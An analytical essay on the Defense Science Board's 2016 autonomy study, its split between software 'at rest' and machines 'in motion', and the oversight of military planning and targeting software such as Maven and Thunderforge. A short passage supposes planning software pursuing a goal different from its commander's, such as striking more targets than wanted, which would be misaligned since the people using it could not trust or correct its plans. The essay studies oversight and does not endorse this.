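# Autonomy at rest and autonomy in motion in defense planning

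## The 2016 Defense Science Board study and the question of scrutiny

The US Defense Science Board's *Summer Study on Autonomy* (2016) distinguishes two categories of military technology, autonomy at rest and autonomy in motion. Systems with autonomy at rest work virtually, in software, and include planning tools and expert advisory systems. Systems with autonomy in motion have a physical presence and include robots and autonomous vehicles. Governments and campaigners have spent years arguing about machines that could kill without a human decision. Software that helps a headquarters choose targets or assign aircraft can also affect who dies, and it is unclear whether anyone checks it as closely.

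### The Board and its study

The Defense Science Board was a federal advisory committee that had given the Secretary of Defense independent advice on scientific and technological questions since the late 1950s, according to Micah Zenko in *The Pentagon Plans for Autonomous Systems*. It mostly produced reports for Congress and military leaders on specific problems, according to Washington Technology's *New Pentagon science-and-innovation board arrives as administration cuts research funding* (2026). In January 2026 the War Department (2026), as the Defense Department now calls itself, announced the board's merger with the Defense Innovation Board, the group behind the Pentagon's ethics principles for AI. The successor, the Science and Technology Innovation Board, had 33 members by June, Edwards (2026) reported in *DOW Names New Science, Technology & Innovation Board Members*. Its first tasks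 concern a test site at Kwajalein Atoll and faster delivery of software.

Frank Kendall, the under secretary in charge of Pentagon acquisition, commissioned the autonomy study in a memo that Inside Defense, a trade news service, dated to 17 November 2014. He wanted to know which activities machines could not yet perform autonomously, when a human had to intervene, what limited the use of autonomy, and how the department might overcome those limits over the next two decades. Tucker (2014), in *The Military's New Year's Resolution for Artificial Intelligence*, quoted the memo at length. Its wording leaves little doubt that Kendall wanted wider use of autonomy, since he asked which problems the department had to solve "to permit greater operational use of autonomy."

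Ruth David, a private consultant, and Paul Nielsen, a retired Air Force major general at the Software Engineering Institute, led the work. More than fifty members joined them from universities, government laboratories and companies such as Amazon, Google, IBM and Boeing. Kendall and Robert Work, then Deputy Secretary of Defense, briefed the group in March 2015. The members met behind closed doors in Irvine, California, for two weeks that August, according to the Department of Defense's *Defense Science Board; Notice of Advisory Committee Meetings* (2015). They stopped gathering information the same month, so the report's account of what machines could do describes the technology of 2015. Publication took another year. The report is dated June 2016, and Kendall's covering memo followed on 1 August, as Inside Defense's *Defense Science Board sees tipping point autonomous technology* (2016)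 noted. C4ISRNET's *DoD releases autonomy study* (2016) covered the release on 24 August.

### What the Board meant by autonomy

On the Defense Science Board's definition, autonomy results when someone delegates a decision to an entity that has authority to act within specific boundaries. The entity, in its report, is a software algorithm. The Board then gave a test for telling autonomous systems from merely automated ones. An automated system follows prescriptive rules that permit no deviation. An autonomous system can "independently compose and select among different courses of action" to reach its goals, and it does so on the basis of what it knows about the world, itself and the situation. (A course of action, in military usage, is one complete option: which forces do what, where and when.)

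In aerial refueling, for example, a program that always sends the nearest tanker to whichever aircraft asks for fuel is automated, however fast it runs. A program that drafts several refueling schedules, compares them against the day's missions and picks one would pass the Board's test for autonomy. The Board did not equate autonomy with total independence. It wrote that no machine or person is truly autonomous in the strict sense, so it sometimes preferred to speak of autonomous capabilities.

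The definition concerns delegated authority, while the test concerns the ability to compose and select options, so the two do not quite coincide. Planning software that drafts three options for a colonel to choose from has that ability but appears to have no authority. The Board nevertheless counted planning and advisory systems as autonomy at rest. This is consistent if we take the staff to have delegated smaller decisions to the software, such as which data to search, how to rank the options, and which to drop before any human sees the list. Nobody approves those decisions one by one, even where a person approves the final plan.

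### The Third Offset and the case for speed

The study fed into the Third Offset strategy, which Defense Secretary Chuck Hagel announced in November 2014, the month of Kendall's memo. Work became its leading advocate. An offset is a way to deter a great power without matching it tank for tank or ship for ship. Work described the two earlier offsets in an interview a year after the announcement, recorded in the Department of Defense's *Reagan Defense Forum* transcript. In the 1950s the United States relied on tactical nuclear weapons to deter a conventional attack on Western Europe. From 1975, after the Soviet Union had reached nuclear parity, it turned to precision-guided weapons. The third offset was meant to counter Russia and China at a time when a rival might have as many guided weapons as the United States and be fighting closer to its own territory.

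Work described five building blocks:

- learning machines, which would respond to cyberattacks, jamming or incoming missiles faster than people can;
- human-machine collaboration, in which a machine helps a person make better decisions sooner;
- assisted human operations, such as wearable electronics and combat apps for troops;
- human-machine combat teaming, which pairs crewed systems with uncrewed ones;
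- autonomous weapons.

He illustrated collaboration with a story from chess. By his account, two amateurs with three personal computers won a 2005 tournament against supercomputers and grandmasters. He said the best current example was the F-35 fighter, which gathers and analyzes large amounts of data and displays the results in the pilot's helmet.

Software for headquarters was central to the strategy from the start, and only one of the five entries covers weapons. *Fast Followers, Learning Machines, and the Third Offset Strategy* (Sadler, 2016) lists that entry as "semi-autonomous" weapons, so the label had evidently not settled. It puts the 2017 budget request for the whole strategy at $18 billion over five years, including $3 billion for teaming between people and machines. When Work returned to the subject in September 2016, he focused mainly on a command network. *Human-Machine Networks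 Will Improve Commander Decisions* (Military.com, 2016) reports that he wanted narrow AI, meaning AI built for particular tasks, to spread gradually across the battlefield and help commanders decide faster.

Work credited the thinking behind the building blocks to two studies, the Board's and a long-range research planning program. He was already citing the views of the Board study's members months before anyone outside government could read their report. He recalled that every one of them had told him they could not prove it but believed AI and autonomy had reached an inflection point.

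That belief became the study's main message. The Defense Science Board concluded that autonomy had reached a "tipping point" in value and that the department had to adopt it faster. It reasoned that quicker decisions would let US forces act before an opponent could complete its own decision cycle. It also argued that because commercial demand was driving the technology, adversaries could buy much of what the Pentagon could buy, and a slow bureaucracy would forfeit the advantage. The Board made 26 recommendations, including a set of demonstration projects, but it ranked changes in how the department designs, tests, buys and governs autonomous systems above any single program. It did not measure the tipping point, which it conceded was "difficult to quantify." The central finding may well have been right, but given that concession and Work's recollection, it was an expert judgment by well-placed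 people, several of whom worked for companies that sell such technology.

Tucker wrote in late 2014, after Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking had warned publicly about AI, that the Board's findings could confirm or refute some of the worst fears about the technology. He also cited the point in Wendell Wallach and Colin Allen's book *Moral Machines* that a machine need not be superintelligent to do great harm if people have given it authority over life-and-death decisions. The Board's definition of autonomy concerns this kind of delegation, but Steven Aftergood observed in the Federation of American Scientists' *Autonomous Military Technology at a “Tipping Point”* that the Board had not considered catastrophic failure modes "in any depth."

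In its 2016 study, the Defense Science Board warned of "high-regret" outcomes, especially where an adversary attacks a system's weak points. It wanted independent teams to attack each design at every stage of development. It also wanted people to be able to tell whether a system in the field was still working within its competence, and to step in if it was not. But the Board treated these measures largely as conditions for the trust that adoption required. How a serious failure might unfold in a campaign, and how far it might spread before anyone noticed, is a separate question.

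### Command, targeting and two kinds of system

Command and control is a commander's exercise of authority over forces, together with the staff, procedures and communications that carry out orders and bring back information. The Defense Science Board called it "one of the most contentious applications of autonomy," but thought autonomy would reduce the time spent selecting targets and assigning missions, and allow plans to change faster once fighting began. A 2012 Board study had judged the command and control of autonomous systems an unsolved problem and had not examined it further.

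The targeting cycle is the repeated sequence that leads from a military aim to an attack and back to a fresh decision. The Board's description of air operations planning can serve as an outline:

1. Commanders set objectives.
2. Planners select targets in general terms, and intelligence staff then identify particular ones.
3. The commander settles the plan, weighing risk against what an attack might achieve.
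4. Staffs coordinate air, land and sea forces.
5. Units carry out the mission, and analysts assess the damage.

In 2016 this often took several days. Software can contribute at every step, while a weapon is indispensable only at the last.

A decision-support system is software that describes, predicts or recommends, and leaves the formal decision to a person. An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, selects targets and applies force to them without further human intervention. The two can share much of their code. An algorithm that picks out rocket launchers in imagery might mark them on an analyst's screen or steer a munition. The two uses differ in whether a person has to act between the selection and the strike, and much of the disagreement about command software is over how much that person's involvement is worth.

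### What counts as scrutiny

Scrutiny here covers several activities that people often treat as one. Senior officials can review a system before the armed forces field it, and can refuse to approve it. Engineers can test whether it meets its specification and how it performs against an opponent trying to break it. Lawyers can examine whether its use would comply with the law of war, which requires, among other things, that attackers distinguish combatants from civilians and avoid disproportionate harm. Officials can report to legislatures or the public on what they have fielded and what went wrong. Governments can negotiate common limits. Public attention is the least formal kind of scrutiny, and it tends to influence how strongly people press for the others.

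A system can receive one kind of scrutiny without the others. A planning tool might undergo thorough software testing but no legal review, and a weapon might attract worldwide protest without governments agreeing on anything. The claim that a class of systems "escapes scrutiny" is therefore vague until someone specifies which kind is missing and what the systems are being compared with.

In 2016, the Defense Science Board held that the overwhelming majority of potential military uses of autonomy were non-lethal, yet skepticism was "almost wholly focused" on weapons with potential for lethality. Press coverage of the Board's own study fits that description. Kendall had asked about every domain of warfare, but Inside Defense introduced the commission as a study of "weapon system autonomy," and a later Popular Science article was headlined *Pentagon Study Scrutinizes The Future Of Autonomous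 Robot War*. Two articles prove little about the press in general, but both presented a study that was partly about planning software as one about weapons or robots.

The Board feared that suspicion of lethal machines would spill over onto harmless and useful software and slow its adoption. It recommended that officials anticipate such cultural objections early. The same lopsidedness supports the opposite worry, that attention to weapons leaves too little for software that affects the use of force from a distance. The systems at issue are command-level AI, meaning AI that helps commanders and staffs understand a situation, choose targets, make plans or assign forces. The argument has four premises:

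1. Command-level AI is mostly autonomy at rest. The Board expected as much, at least to begin with: it predicted that the first combat uses of autonomy would help commanders and staffs understand the situation and plan missions.
2. The strictest rules apply to weapons. In the United States the main example is Directive 3000.09, the Defense Department's policy on autonomy in weapon systems.
3. Human approval is too weak a safeguard to justify leaving advisory software out. The Board gave this some indirect support when it noted how badly people cope when they must suddenly take over a problem that a machine has been handling. Approving a recommendation is a different task, however, and needs its own evidence.
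4. No other oversight makes up the difference. The Board wanted better testing for all software-dominated systems, weapons or not, but a recommendation from 2016 does not settle what the department went on to do.

If all four premises hold, command-level AI goes without scrutiny that it needs. The argument can fail in several ways. If human approval is a dependable check, command software would still receive less scrutiny than weapons do, but the gap would do little harm. If ordinary testing, legal duties or legislative oversight already cover this software, the gap would be small or absent, regardless of what the weapons directive covers. And if much command-level AI is in fact part of weapon systems, the strict rules might already apply to it.

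## What separates autonomy at rest from autonomy in motion

The Defense Science Board distinguished autonomy at rest from autonomy in motion, "in broad terms," by whether a system operates virtually or has "a presence in the physical world." All software runs on physical hardware, so presence has to mean more than taking up space. The Board added that robotics typically gives an intelligent system additional sensors, actuators (the parts that push, grip or steer) and mobility. On this reading, a system with autonomy in motion senses its surroundings and changes them by moving or handling things. A system with autonomy at rest takes in and produces data, and a person or another machine has to act on its output for it to have a physical effect.

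The Board illustrated both categories with Amazon. For autonomy at rest, it cited the company's recommendation engine, which collected large amounts of data about customers and suggested products to them. For autonomy in motion, it cited a fully autonomous line that packed books for shipment and the mobile warehouse robots made by Kiva Systems, which Amazon bought in 2012 after warehouse work had become a bottleneck. Although the engine is software, a change in its suggestions changes which boxes the robots have to carry. Amazon had also patented a method for shipping goods before anyone ordered them, in which the company sends out a package based on a software forecast and adds the full address later.

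### What the criterion leaves out

In 2016, many of the machines that people picture when they hear "autonomous" had little autonomy. The US military owned more than 11,000 unmanned aircraft, about 40 percent of all its aircraft, but the Defense Science Board noted that people operated the vast majority of the military's unmanned systems by remote control. Most ground robots used autonomy almost exclusively to navigate and avoid obstacles. Meanwhile, automated tools in the American payment card industry monitored more than 1,200 transactions a second and identified fraudulent ones within ten milliseconds, too fast for a person to review each one.

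So the two categories are not steps on a scale. *Autonomous Horizons* (Zacharias, Rogers and colleagues, 2019), a study from the office of the Air Force's chief scientist, reports that an earlier Board task force advised the department in 2012 that designers should stop assigning levels of autonomy. Designers should instead state which mental tasks fall to the person and which to the computer, and accept that the split may change from one phase of a mission to the next.

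The labels also don't indicate how much authority a system has. The Defense Logistics Agency, which supplies the armed services, used commercial software that the Defense Science Board said made order processing, contract solicitation and contract award "essentially autonomous." Some of that software might count only as automated under the Board's stricter test, which requires a system to compose its own options. Even so, the software appears to have had more authority than the undersea vehicles in one of the Board's proposals, which would need a remote operator to confirm that an object was a mine.

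Whether a system is at rest or in motion also doesn't determine how lethal it is or how large its consequences are. A mine-hunting vehicle is in motion and is meant to prevent deaths, while planning software at rest can put a building on a target list. The Board also proposed a system that would trace the causes of unrest abroad and show national leaders where events might lead. A bad forecast from that system could do far more damage than a warehouse robot that drops a shelf. The categories are loosely connected to lethality, because a weapon has to be physical at the point where it does harm, but the decision that leads to the harm can come much earlier, from a computer hundreds of miles away.

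### Sorting the Board's proposals

The Defense Science Board proposed ten demonstration projects that it thought could begin immediately, and grouped them by military purpose: battlespace awareness, protection, force application and logistics. It added five "stretch problems," harder goals that it wanted companies, universities and military users to tackle through repeated competitions. The labels in the last column of the table below are interpretations, based on applying the criterion of physical presence to the Board's descriptions, and some entries could reasonably be labeled differently.

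| Proposal | What the system would do | Category |
|---|---|---|
| Cyberattack warning agents | Search open sources for signs of attack, on a cue from classified intelligence | At rest |
| Onboard autonomy for sensing | Pick out the useful parts of sensor data aboard an unmanned aircraft | Mixed |
| Intelligence from seized media | Extract people, places and plans from captured phones and computers | At rest |
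| Dynamic spectrum management | Share out radio frequencies among sensors, radios and jammers | Mixed |
| Undersea vehicles for clearing mines | Find, identify and help destroy sea mines | In motion |
| Automated cyber response | Draw up and carry out responses to network attacks | At rest |
| Undersea vehicles for offensive mining | Travel to an area and attack ships there | In motion |
| Unmanned aircraft for small ground units | Watch, jam and strike on behalf of squads and platoons | In motion |
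| Predictive logistics | Recommend supply plans and position critical supplies | At rest |
| Adaptive logistics for rapid deployment | Plan for and help run a movable robotic warehouse | Mixed |
| Stretch problem: social movements | Trace the causes of unrest and project possible outcomes | At rest |
| Stretch problem: swarms | Coordinate large numbers of cheap machines | In motion |
| Stretch problem: Internet of Things | Detect intruders in networks of connected devices | At rest |
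| Stretch problem: vehicle cyber resilience | Keep a vehicle's computers working under attack | Mixed |
| Stretch problem: air operations planning | Plan the missions of an air campaign | At rest |

Seven of the fifteen count as at rest, four as in motion and four as mixed. But mixed projects account for more than half the proposed spending on demonstrations. The Board's cost estimates for the ten demonstration projects total $1.15 billion to $1.21 billion, of which $690 million is for the three mixed projects. Spectrum management alone would cost $580 million.

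The clearest example of autonomy in motion is a minefield. In its eighteenth recommendation, the Defense Science Board asked the Navy and DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, to run a three-year experiment costing about $60 million. A submerged vehicle, perhaps close to 100 feet long, would travel by itself to a chosen area and release smaller armed vehicles or torpedoes. Each would use target-recognition software to compare its sensor readings with a database of ships' sounds and radio emissions. After recognizing a target, it would steer toward the ship and explode. Ideally, the remaining vehicles would then spread out to close the gap, though the Board warned that this would be difficult if the field had to stay hidden and could barely communicate.

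The Board planned to build up to this in phases. Surface craft would first demonstrate that they could home in on warships and cooperate to hold a chokepoint. If that went well, a field of torpedoes would repeat the trial underwater, and finally the large vehicle would lay the field itself, using dummy charges. The Board acknowledged that commercial undersea vehicles were generally too slow to catch a ship and might carry too little explosive to sink one, so they might have to lie in wait as ordinary mines do.

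The Board's three demonstrations of autonomy in motion differ in who decides to use explosives. People would control the minefield mainly by sending a signal, possibly disguised as the noise of local shipping or sea animals, that activates its vehicles. The large vehicle could also relay orders for "limited minefield control." People would be more closely involved in the other two projects. In the mine-clearing project, operators would confirm each identification and retain control over the destruction of the mine. The aircraft supporting ground units could do most of their work without a link to anyone, but would need one "when lethal force is a factor."

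### Cases that fall between the two

Onboard sensing shows how easily a program can move from autonomy at rest to autonomy in motion. By 2015, airborne cameras were collecting far more data than radio links could carry, and analysts on the ground still reviewed much of the video by hand. The Air Force and DARPA already had ground-based software for combining and screening such data. One Air Force tool had detected moving people and vehicles with more than 90 percent success. The Defense Science Board wanted to adapt tools of this kind to run on an unmanned aircraft about the size of a business jet and select which data to transmit. Its goal was a better than 90 percent likelihood that information about a target would be transmitted.

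Such software is at rest on the ground, but on the aircraft it becomes part of a machine that flies, and the Board expected it to redirect the sensors in response to what they found. An analyst who doubts a ground-based program can go back to the full recording, but one who receives only extracts from the aircraft cannot see, during the mission, what the software left out. The Board wanted the full data kept for later retraining, but that would not help the analyst at the time.

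Spectrum management is hard to classify for a different reason. The armed forces assigned radio frequencies by hand and largely in advance, so they could not adapt when conditions changed. Under the Board's proposal, sensors, radios and jammers would negotiate frequencies among themselves according to central rules. The largest version would cover thousands of friendly and hostile systems across a theater of war, and would reduce interference between friendly units while making electronic attacks on the enemy as effective as possible. The decisions consist entirely of data, but they result in an antenna emitting radio energy, which is physical and can blind a radar even though nothing has to move. The criterion cannot settle whether an emission amounts to "a presence in the physical world."

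In cyber resilience for vehicles, the autonomous function can be digital even though the vehicle is physical. Suppose a soldier drives a truck whose software detects an intruder and isolates part of the truck's computer network. The only autonomous function is digital, but a mistake could still have physical consequences, such as leaving the truck stranded.

The robotic warehouse divides more neatly into planning software, which works out what to stock and ship, and robots, which move the shelves. The Defense Science Board labeled such parts separately in Amazon's case, but it also wrote that autonomous function exists "at a system level rather than a component level." If the whole warehouse is one system, all of it is in motion, including the planner, but the planner is at rest if it counts as a system of its own. The Board gave no rule for deciding where one system ends and another begins.

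### Whether an adviser can be autonomous

The Defense Science Board defined autonomy as delegated authority, but an expert advisory system only gives advice. One of the Board's commercial examples, IBM's Watson for Oncology, had taken in more than 12 million pages of medical material and could recommend courses of treatment within 30 seconds. The oncologist still had to choose a treatment, so it is not obvious what authority anyone had delegated to the system.

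The most likely candidate is the choice of which options to show. The Board's list of capabilities likely to arrive soon included "option generation, pruning," where pruning means discarding options. Suppose a planning program compares 4,000 ways to assign aircraft to targets and shows a colonel the three it ranks highest. The colonel picks one, but the software has already rejected 3,997 others that nobody will look at. A secretary who decides which letters reach a minister has similar power, even without answering any of them.

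How much power this is depends on what else the person can see. Greg Zacharias, then the Air Force's chief scientist, included a useful calculation in a 2016 slide briefing (Zacharias, in *Autonomous Horizons*). He took a person who is right 90 percent of the time and a machine that is right 85 percent of the time, and combined them in two ways:

- In parallel, both examine the evidence, and the pair succeeds if either is right. The chance of success is 1 − (0.10 × 0.15) = 0.985, or 98.5 percent.
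- In series, one works from what the other passes on, and the pair succeeds only if both are right. The chance of success is 0.90 × 0.85 = 0.765, or 76.5 percent.

In the serial arrangement, the person does worse with the machine than without it. The parallel figure is optimistic, since it depends on the two making unrelated mistakes and being able to tell who is right whenever they disagree. The serial figure may be too pessimistic, because an experienced officer will sometimes notice that a list of options looks wrong. Even so, the comparison shows that taking advice involves real delegation when a colonel sees only the list, and little when the colonel can study the original intelligence.

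There are two objections to this account of advice. The first is that it may cover too much, since any search engine ranks some results out of sight. This would not have troubled the Board, which listed web search and recommendation engines among the less well-known uses of autonomy. Its test for mere automation also excludes the simplest filters, such as a rule that drops every target beyond a certain range. The second objection is harder to answer. The Board's definition requires an *authorized* entity, but commanders seldom issue an order permitting software to discard options. Software tends to end up doing so because of how engineers built it, or because a busy staff stopped checking. Nobody knowingly granted that authority, so it fits poorly with a definition built on delegation.

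Perhaps the category "autonomy at rest" is too wide. The Board introduced its two terms as categories of "intelligent systems," meaning systems that apply AI to a particular problem, and a program can be intelligent without having authority to do anything. "Autonomy at rest" would then include both software that acts, such as a program that blocks a cyberattack, and software that is intelligent but cannot act on its own. Other official definitions give this view some support. Zacharias and colleagues quoted one from the Air Force Research Laboratory in 2013, which required "a degree of self-government and self-directed behavior" and described the system as having the human's proxy for decisions, which software that submits a recommendation and waits does not have.

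Evidence about how people use advice is mixed. Zacharias and colleagues observed that decision aids often lengthen the time a person takes to decide, without the hoped-for gain in accuracy, because the person also has to evaluate the advice. The extra time suggests that the person is still making the decision. Yet Zacharias also warned in his slides that filtering information can bias a person's attention, and that performance can suffer even when software only generates options. If seeing a list of options can make people perform worse, then choosing what goes on the list has some influence on the outcome.

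Excluding advisory functions from the category would create a different problem. The Board's predictive logistics project would both recommend supply plans and decide on its own where to position critical supplies. Only part of the program would then count as autonomous, and an administrator could move a task into or out of that part by changing a setting. This classification would be untidy, but the distinction matters because a program that can order a shipment has more authority than one that can only suggest it.

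The view that advice delegates the choice of options fits the Board's text better. Excluding advisory and planning systems from autonomy at rest would remove the only examples in the Board's definition. But under that view, autonomy depends partly on the people using the software. A hurried headquarters delegates more to the same planning software than one whose staff have time to go back to the evidence, yet the software is classed as "at rest" in both.

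### Two thought experiments

A program that recognizes rocket launchers in aerial images could be part of either kind of autonomy. On a server at headquarters, where it would put a red box around each suspected launcher for an analyst to examine, it would be autonomy at rest. If engineers then copied it, unchanged, to a drone that used the result to aim a missile, it would become part of autonomy in motion, even though it would still make the same mistakes on the same images.

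Some of the changes do come from the move. A drone can lose its radio link, ice can form on its wings, and an enemy can feed it false navigation signals. The Defense Science Board discussed all of these as things an autonomous machine needs to detect. Engineers therefore have to test the drone in ways that would make no sense for a server, which is the best argument for having the distinction. But the greater danger of the armed drone comes from the missile and the lack of an analyst. The program would also be dangerous on the server if its output went directly to an artillery battery, and removing the drone's missile would remove most of the danger.

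Someone might object that the server and the battery form a single system with a physical presence, so the arrangement was never at rest. This follows from the Board's remark that autonomy exists at the level of the system. It also means that plugging in a cable elsewhere can turn software at rest into software in motion, even if no one alters or moves the software.

It is more sensible to label a whole system than to label its parts separately. Imagine a server that steers a hundred drones, which have motors, cameras and simple autopilots and follow the server's instructions exactly. The Defense Science Board defined an unmanned aircraft *system* to include ground stations, communications and command systems along with the aircraft, so the server belongs to a system in motion. If we labeled the parts separately, the server would be at rest, and the drones would be merely automated by the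 Board's test, since their orders permit no deviation. A hundred aircraft would be flying without pilots, yet nothing would count as autonomy in motion.

If the same server sent the same instructions to a hundred human pilots, it would be a planning tool, the standard example of autonomy at rest. The calculations would be identical, and the aircraft might end up over the same targets. The difference is that a hundred people would read the orders before anything happened, and any of them could query or refuse an order. A fleet run from one server also has a weakness that the Board wanted to avoid in its project for ground units. The project's 10 to 40 aircraft would divide up the work among themselves and keep going when communications failed, but drones that depend on a server for every choice could not.

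These cases weaken the premise that command-level AI is mostly autonomy at rest. The premise is plausible for software whose output goes to a staff officer's screen, but less so as armed forces connect headquarters software directly to uncrewed machines, because on the whole-system view that software is then in motion. Whether a person stands between the output and its physical effect seems to matter more than where the computer is. Headquarters software has often had a person in that position only because headquarters have traditionally sent their orders to people.

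### Later use of the terms

The Air Force was distinguishing vehicles from software before the Board published its report. In 2015, the first volume of the Air Force's *Autonomous Horizons* discussed the advantages of "unmanned systems and autonomous software." In his 2016 briefing, Zacharias separated decision-aiding, in which people team with autonomous "systems," from combat teaming, in which they team with autonomous "platforms." He classed the F-35 pilot's helmet display as decision-aiding, along with the Pilot's Associate, a program to develop software that would advise a pilot in flight.

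A Naval Research Advisory Committee study (U.S. Navy, 2017) adopted the Board's term "at rest" but not "in motion." It opened by claiming that autonomy, "both mobile and 'at rest,'" would transform warfare as completely as gunpowder or electricity had. The committee was particularly interested in software that learns, which it considered a new element of both advanced unmanned systems and autonomy at rest. Because data continually reshapes such software and parts of it are effectively black boxes, the committee judged that many established methods for testing complex systems, including those for aircraft software, would not work. By the committee's account, both categories share one of the hardest problems in checking autonomous systems.

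The committee also recommended looser restrictions on cheap systems, arguing that a machine worth tens of millions of dollars needs different precautions from one that costs a small fraction of that. This is reasonable if the main risk is losing the machine, but it is poor guidance for planning software, because a program that costs little to build or copy could still affect every mission in a campaign.

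CNA (2017), a research organization, described "autonomy" as a deceptively obvious word and set out to examine the difficulties behind it. Recent breakthroughs in AI had prompted the study, including a computer program's defeat of the Go champion Lee Sedol. Although a Go program is about as virtual as autonomy can be, CNA framed the military challenge around fleets of unmanned systems with higher levels of autonomy, an example of how readily discussion of autonomy turns to vehicles.

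By 2019, Zacharias and colleagues were using both of the Board's terms, and they credited "autonomy in motion" to Craig Fields, the Board's chairman. They applied the terms to six areas of Air Force work that Zacharias had shown in his 2016 slides without such labels. They classed remotely piloted vehicles, crewed cockpits and space systems as autonomy in motion, and cyber operations, air traffic control, and command and intelligence work as autonomy at rest. They described the first group as "platform-centric" and the second as "enterprise-centric," meaning that its uses run through an organization and its networks.

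The 2019 scheme is close to the Board's distinction but classifies some systems differently. Zacharias and colleagues wrote that current remotely piloted vehicles were "in no sense autonomous," so the label "in motion" evidently covered vehicles that could be given autonomy, whether or not they had any yet. They also discussed the Pilot's Associate under crewed cockpits, in the "in motion" group, although an expert adviser is a typical case of autonomy at rest by the Board's criterion. Their scheme counts software that advises a pilot as in motion because the pilot is sitting in an aircraft, but it counts software that gives a commander the same kind of advice as at rest.

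## Planning and analysis software in command

The first premise, that command-level AI is mostly at rest, depends on what the software does and who or what receives its output. The Defense Science Board examined the planning of an air campaign in detail, and its example shows that a headquarters could hand many decisions to software without buying any robots.

### Planning an air campaign in an hour

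In a large air campaign, a staff draws up a master air attack plan, which becomes the core of the air tasking order, the daily order that assigns aircraft to missions and targets. The Defense Science Board found that the master plan took 12 hours to prepare and that planners had to finish it 24 hours before the missions began. This left time to write and send out the tasking order and for each unit to plan its missions in detail. Planners therefore had to start at least 36 hours ahead, using information that could be out of date by takeoff. A large operation needed as many as 40 to 50 people, who worked mostly by hand, with separate computer models for individual aircraft and weapons effects.

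Air commanders had already found ways to attack faster than this timetable allowed. By the Board's account, the time between identifying a target and destroying it fell below 20 minutes in Afghanistan. In Iraq, commanders then formally adopted the practice of sending aircraft without planned targets to a defined area called a "kill box." Almost 80 percent of the targets they struck were outside the formal tasking process, although the master plan still decided which aircraft went to which box. Both wars were against weaker opponents. The Board was more worried about an enemy of similar strength, which could prepare several plans, start one as a decoy, and switch to another too late for the Americans to adapt.

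The Board therefore asked the Air Force Research Laboratory to produce a new master plan and tasking order within one hour of target development, the work of identifying and studying particular targets. At least two rival teams would compete to meet successively shorter deadlines, such as 12 hours, then six, then one. The final test would be at Red Flag, a realistic air combat exercise. The Board put the cost at $25 million a year and acknowledged that tools that could shorten the process tenfold did not yet exist.

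The Defense Science Board named four functions that software would perform. It did not spell out the decisions involved in each, but they would probably include the following:

- **Analyzing intelligence.** The software decides which images, signals and reports deserve attention, and in what order.
- **Interpreting it.** The software decides what the data mean, for example that a row of trucks is a missile battery and that it has not moved since yesterday.
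- **Generating options.** The software puts together combinations of aircraft, weapons, escorts and tankers, and decides which combinations to drop.
- **Allocating resources.** The software decides which targets get the scarce aircraft today and which have to wait.

Commanders would still set the objectives and approve the result. The Board listed "goal definition" and "judgment, intuition" among the capabilities that machines might acquire only in the long term. But the plan a commander approves would be the product of all four functions, and the commander would see little of the first two. Micah Zenko, writing for the Council on Foreign Relations, saw the proposal as another example of machines making warfare easier, faster and safer for American troops.

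A rough calculation shows what the one-hour goal would do to human attention, if the staff stayed the same size:

- Under the manual process, 12 hours × 40 to 50 people = 480 to 600 person-hours.
- Under the goal, 1 hour × 40 to 50 people = 40 to 50 person-hours.

Suppose a plan contains 1,000 missions. The staff can spend an average of 36 minutes on each mission with 600 person-hours, but only three minutes with 50. If the headquarters also used the software to cut its planning staff to ten, the average would drop to 36 seconds. These figures slightly understate the change, because the single hour also includes writing the tasking order, which staffs used to do after the 12 hours.

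Some of the time could be lost without harm, because planners who work with disconnected models presumably spend much of their day moving figures from one to another. But even if clerical work accounted for 500 of the 600 person-hours, the remaining 100 hours of judgment would have to fit into 50. Software can make up some of the difference, since it can check the fuel for every aircraft in seconds and does not get tired, but it would have more trouble detecting that a target makes no sense given what the commander said yesterday.

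The Board also wanted planning to be a "continuous, background process" that would go on during missions. The software would work out responses to possible events in advance, compare the plan with what was happening, and assess whether the differences justified large-scale replanning. If an attack closed a tanker base, for instance, the software could have a revised refueling schedule ready before staff had finished telephoning the squadrons.

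Continuous planning would help commanders, but it would also make a plan harder to review. The manual process gives a commander a finished plan at a known time to go through with legal and intelligence advisers, whereas continuous planning would produce a stream of mostly small revisions. Each might be reasonable, yet together they could turn the plan into one that nobody would have approved at the start. The software would also influence when people look at the plan again, because it would make the first assessment of whether events had departed from the plan far enough to matter. The Board recognized that a better tool would not be enough without changes to workflow and staffing.

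### What the Board said about command

The Board's general remarks on command and control were more cautious than its air-planning proposal. It regarded the use of autonomy in command and control as contentious, and it did not claim to have solved the problem of commanding autonomous systems, which the Defense Science Board's *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems* (2012) had left open. It reasoned that every act of war has to follow policy, so in a sense no behavior is completely autonomous, and it held that most autonomous combat systems should work under a field commander's direct oversight. Only people would be able to change the rules of engagement, which state when forces may attack. This establishes who has authority over a plan, but it doesn't ensure that the commander understands why the software produced it.

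The Board was aware of this difficulty and reported that commanders had significant concerns. It wanted software that could justify its recommendations "in principled terms." Commanders and staffs would also need training, and data sets for teaching a system to react to subtle or unexpected changes. These requests are sensible, but they conflict with the one-hour goal because people need time to read explanations. At three minutes a mission, a planner could read perhaps a page about each one and would have no time left to investigate anything that seemed wrong.

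Even a correct explanation might show that the software had a different goal from its users. The Board recalled airline accidents of the 1990s in which the crew was trying to stay on course for landing while the flight computer was working to abort the landing and climb. Planning software could similarly maximize the number of targets struck this week when the commander wanted to save tankers and munitions for next week. Each mission could then look sound, and the mistake would be visible only in the plan as a whole.

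### Maven and Thunderforge

Palantir's Maven Smart System is probably now the most widely used American command software. The US military was already using it in every combatant command by March 2026, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026). It presents information on a digital map and can process data ranging from the weather to troop locations. It also uses AI to help identify strike targets, as The Business Standard reported in *Pentagon to adopt Palantir AI as core US military system*.

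In a memo dated 9 March 2026, Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg made Maven a program of record, an established program with regular funding. This gave software that began as an aid to analysts a permanent role in command. DefenseScoop (2026), which obtained the memo, quoted Feinberg's view that the change would support "deliberate, sustained development" and integration across the whole department. He wanted it complete by the end of the fiscal year, 30 September. DefenseScoop's *DOD components face ‘aggressive’ timeline for Maven Smart System transition* (2026) described that schedule as ambitious.

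Maven covers the analytical part of the Board's air-planning problem, and Thunderforge covers more of the planning. Thunderforge is a project of the Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon's office in Silicon Valley. In March 2025 the unit awarded a prototype contract to Scale AI, which works with Microsoft and the military software and drone maker Anduril. DefenseScoop (2025) reported that Indo-Pacific Command and European Command would receive the software first. According to Defense One (2025), the unit wanted it to help with "campaign development, theater-wide resource allocation, and strategic assessment." These tasks concern whole regions and months of operations, so they are much higher-level than assigning individual aircraft.

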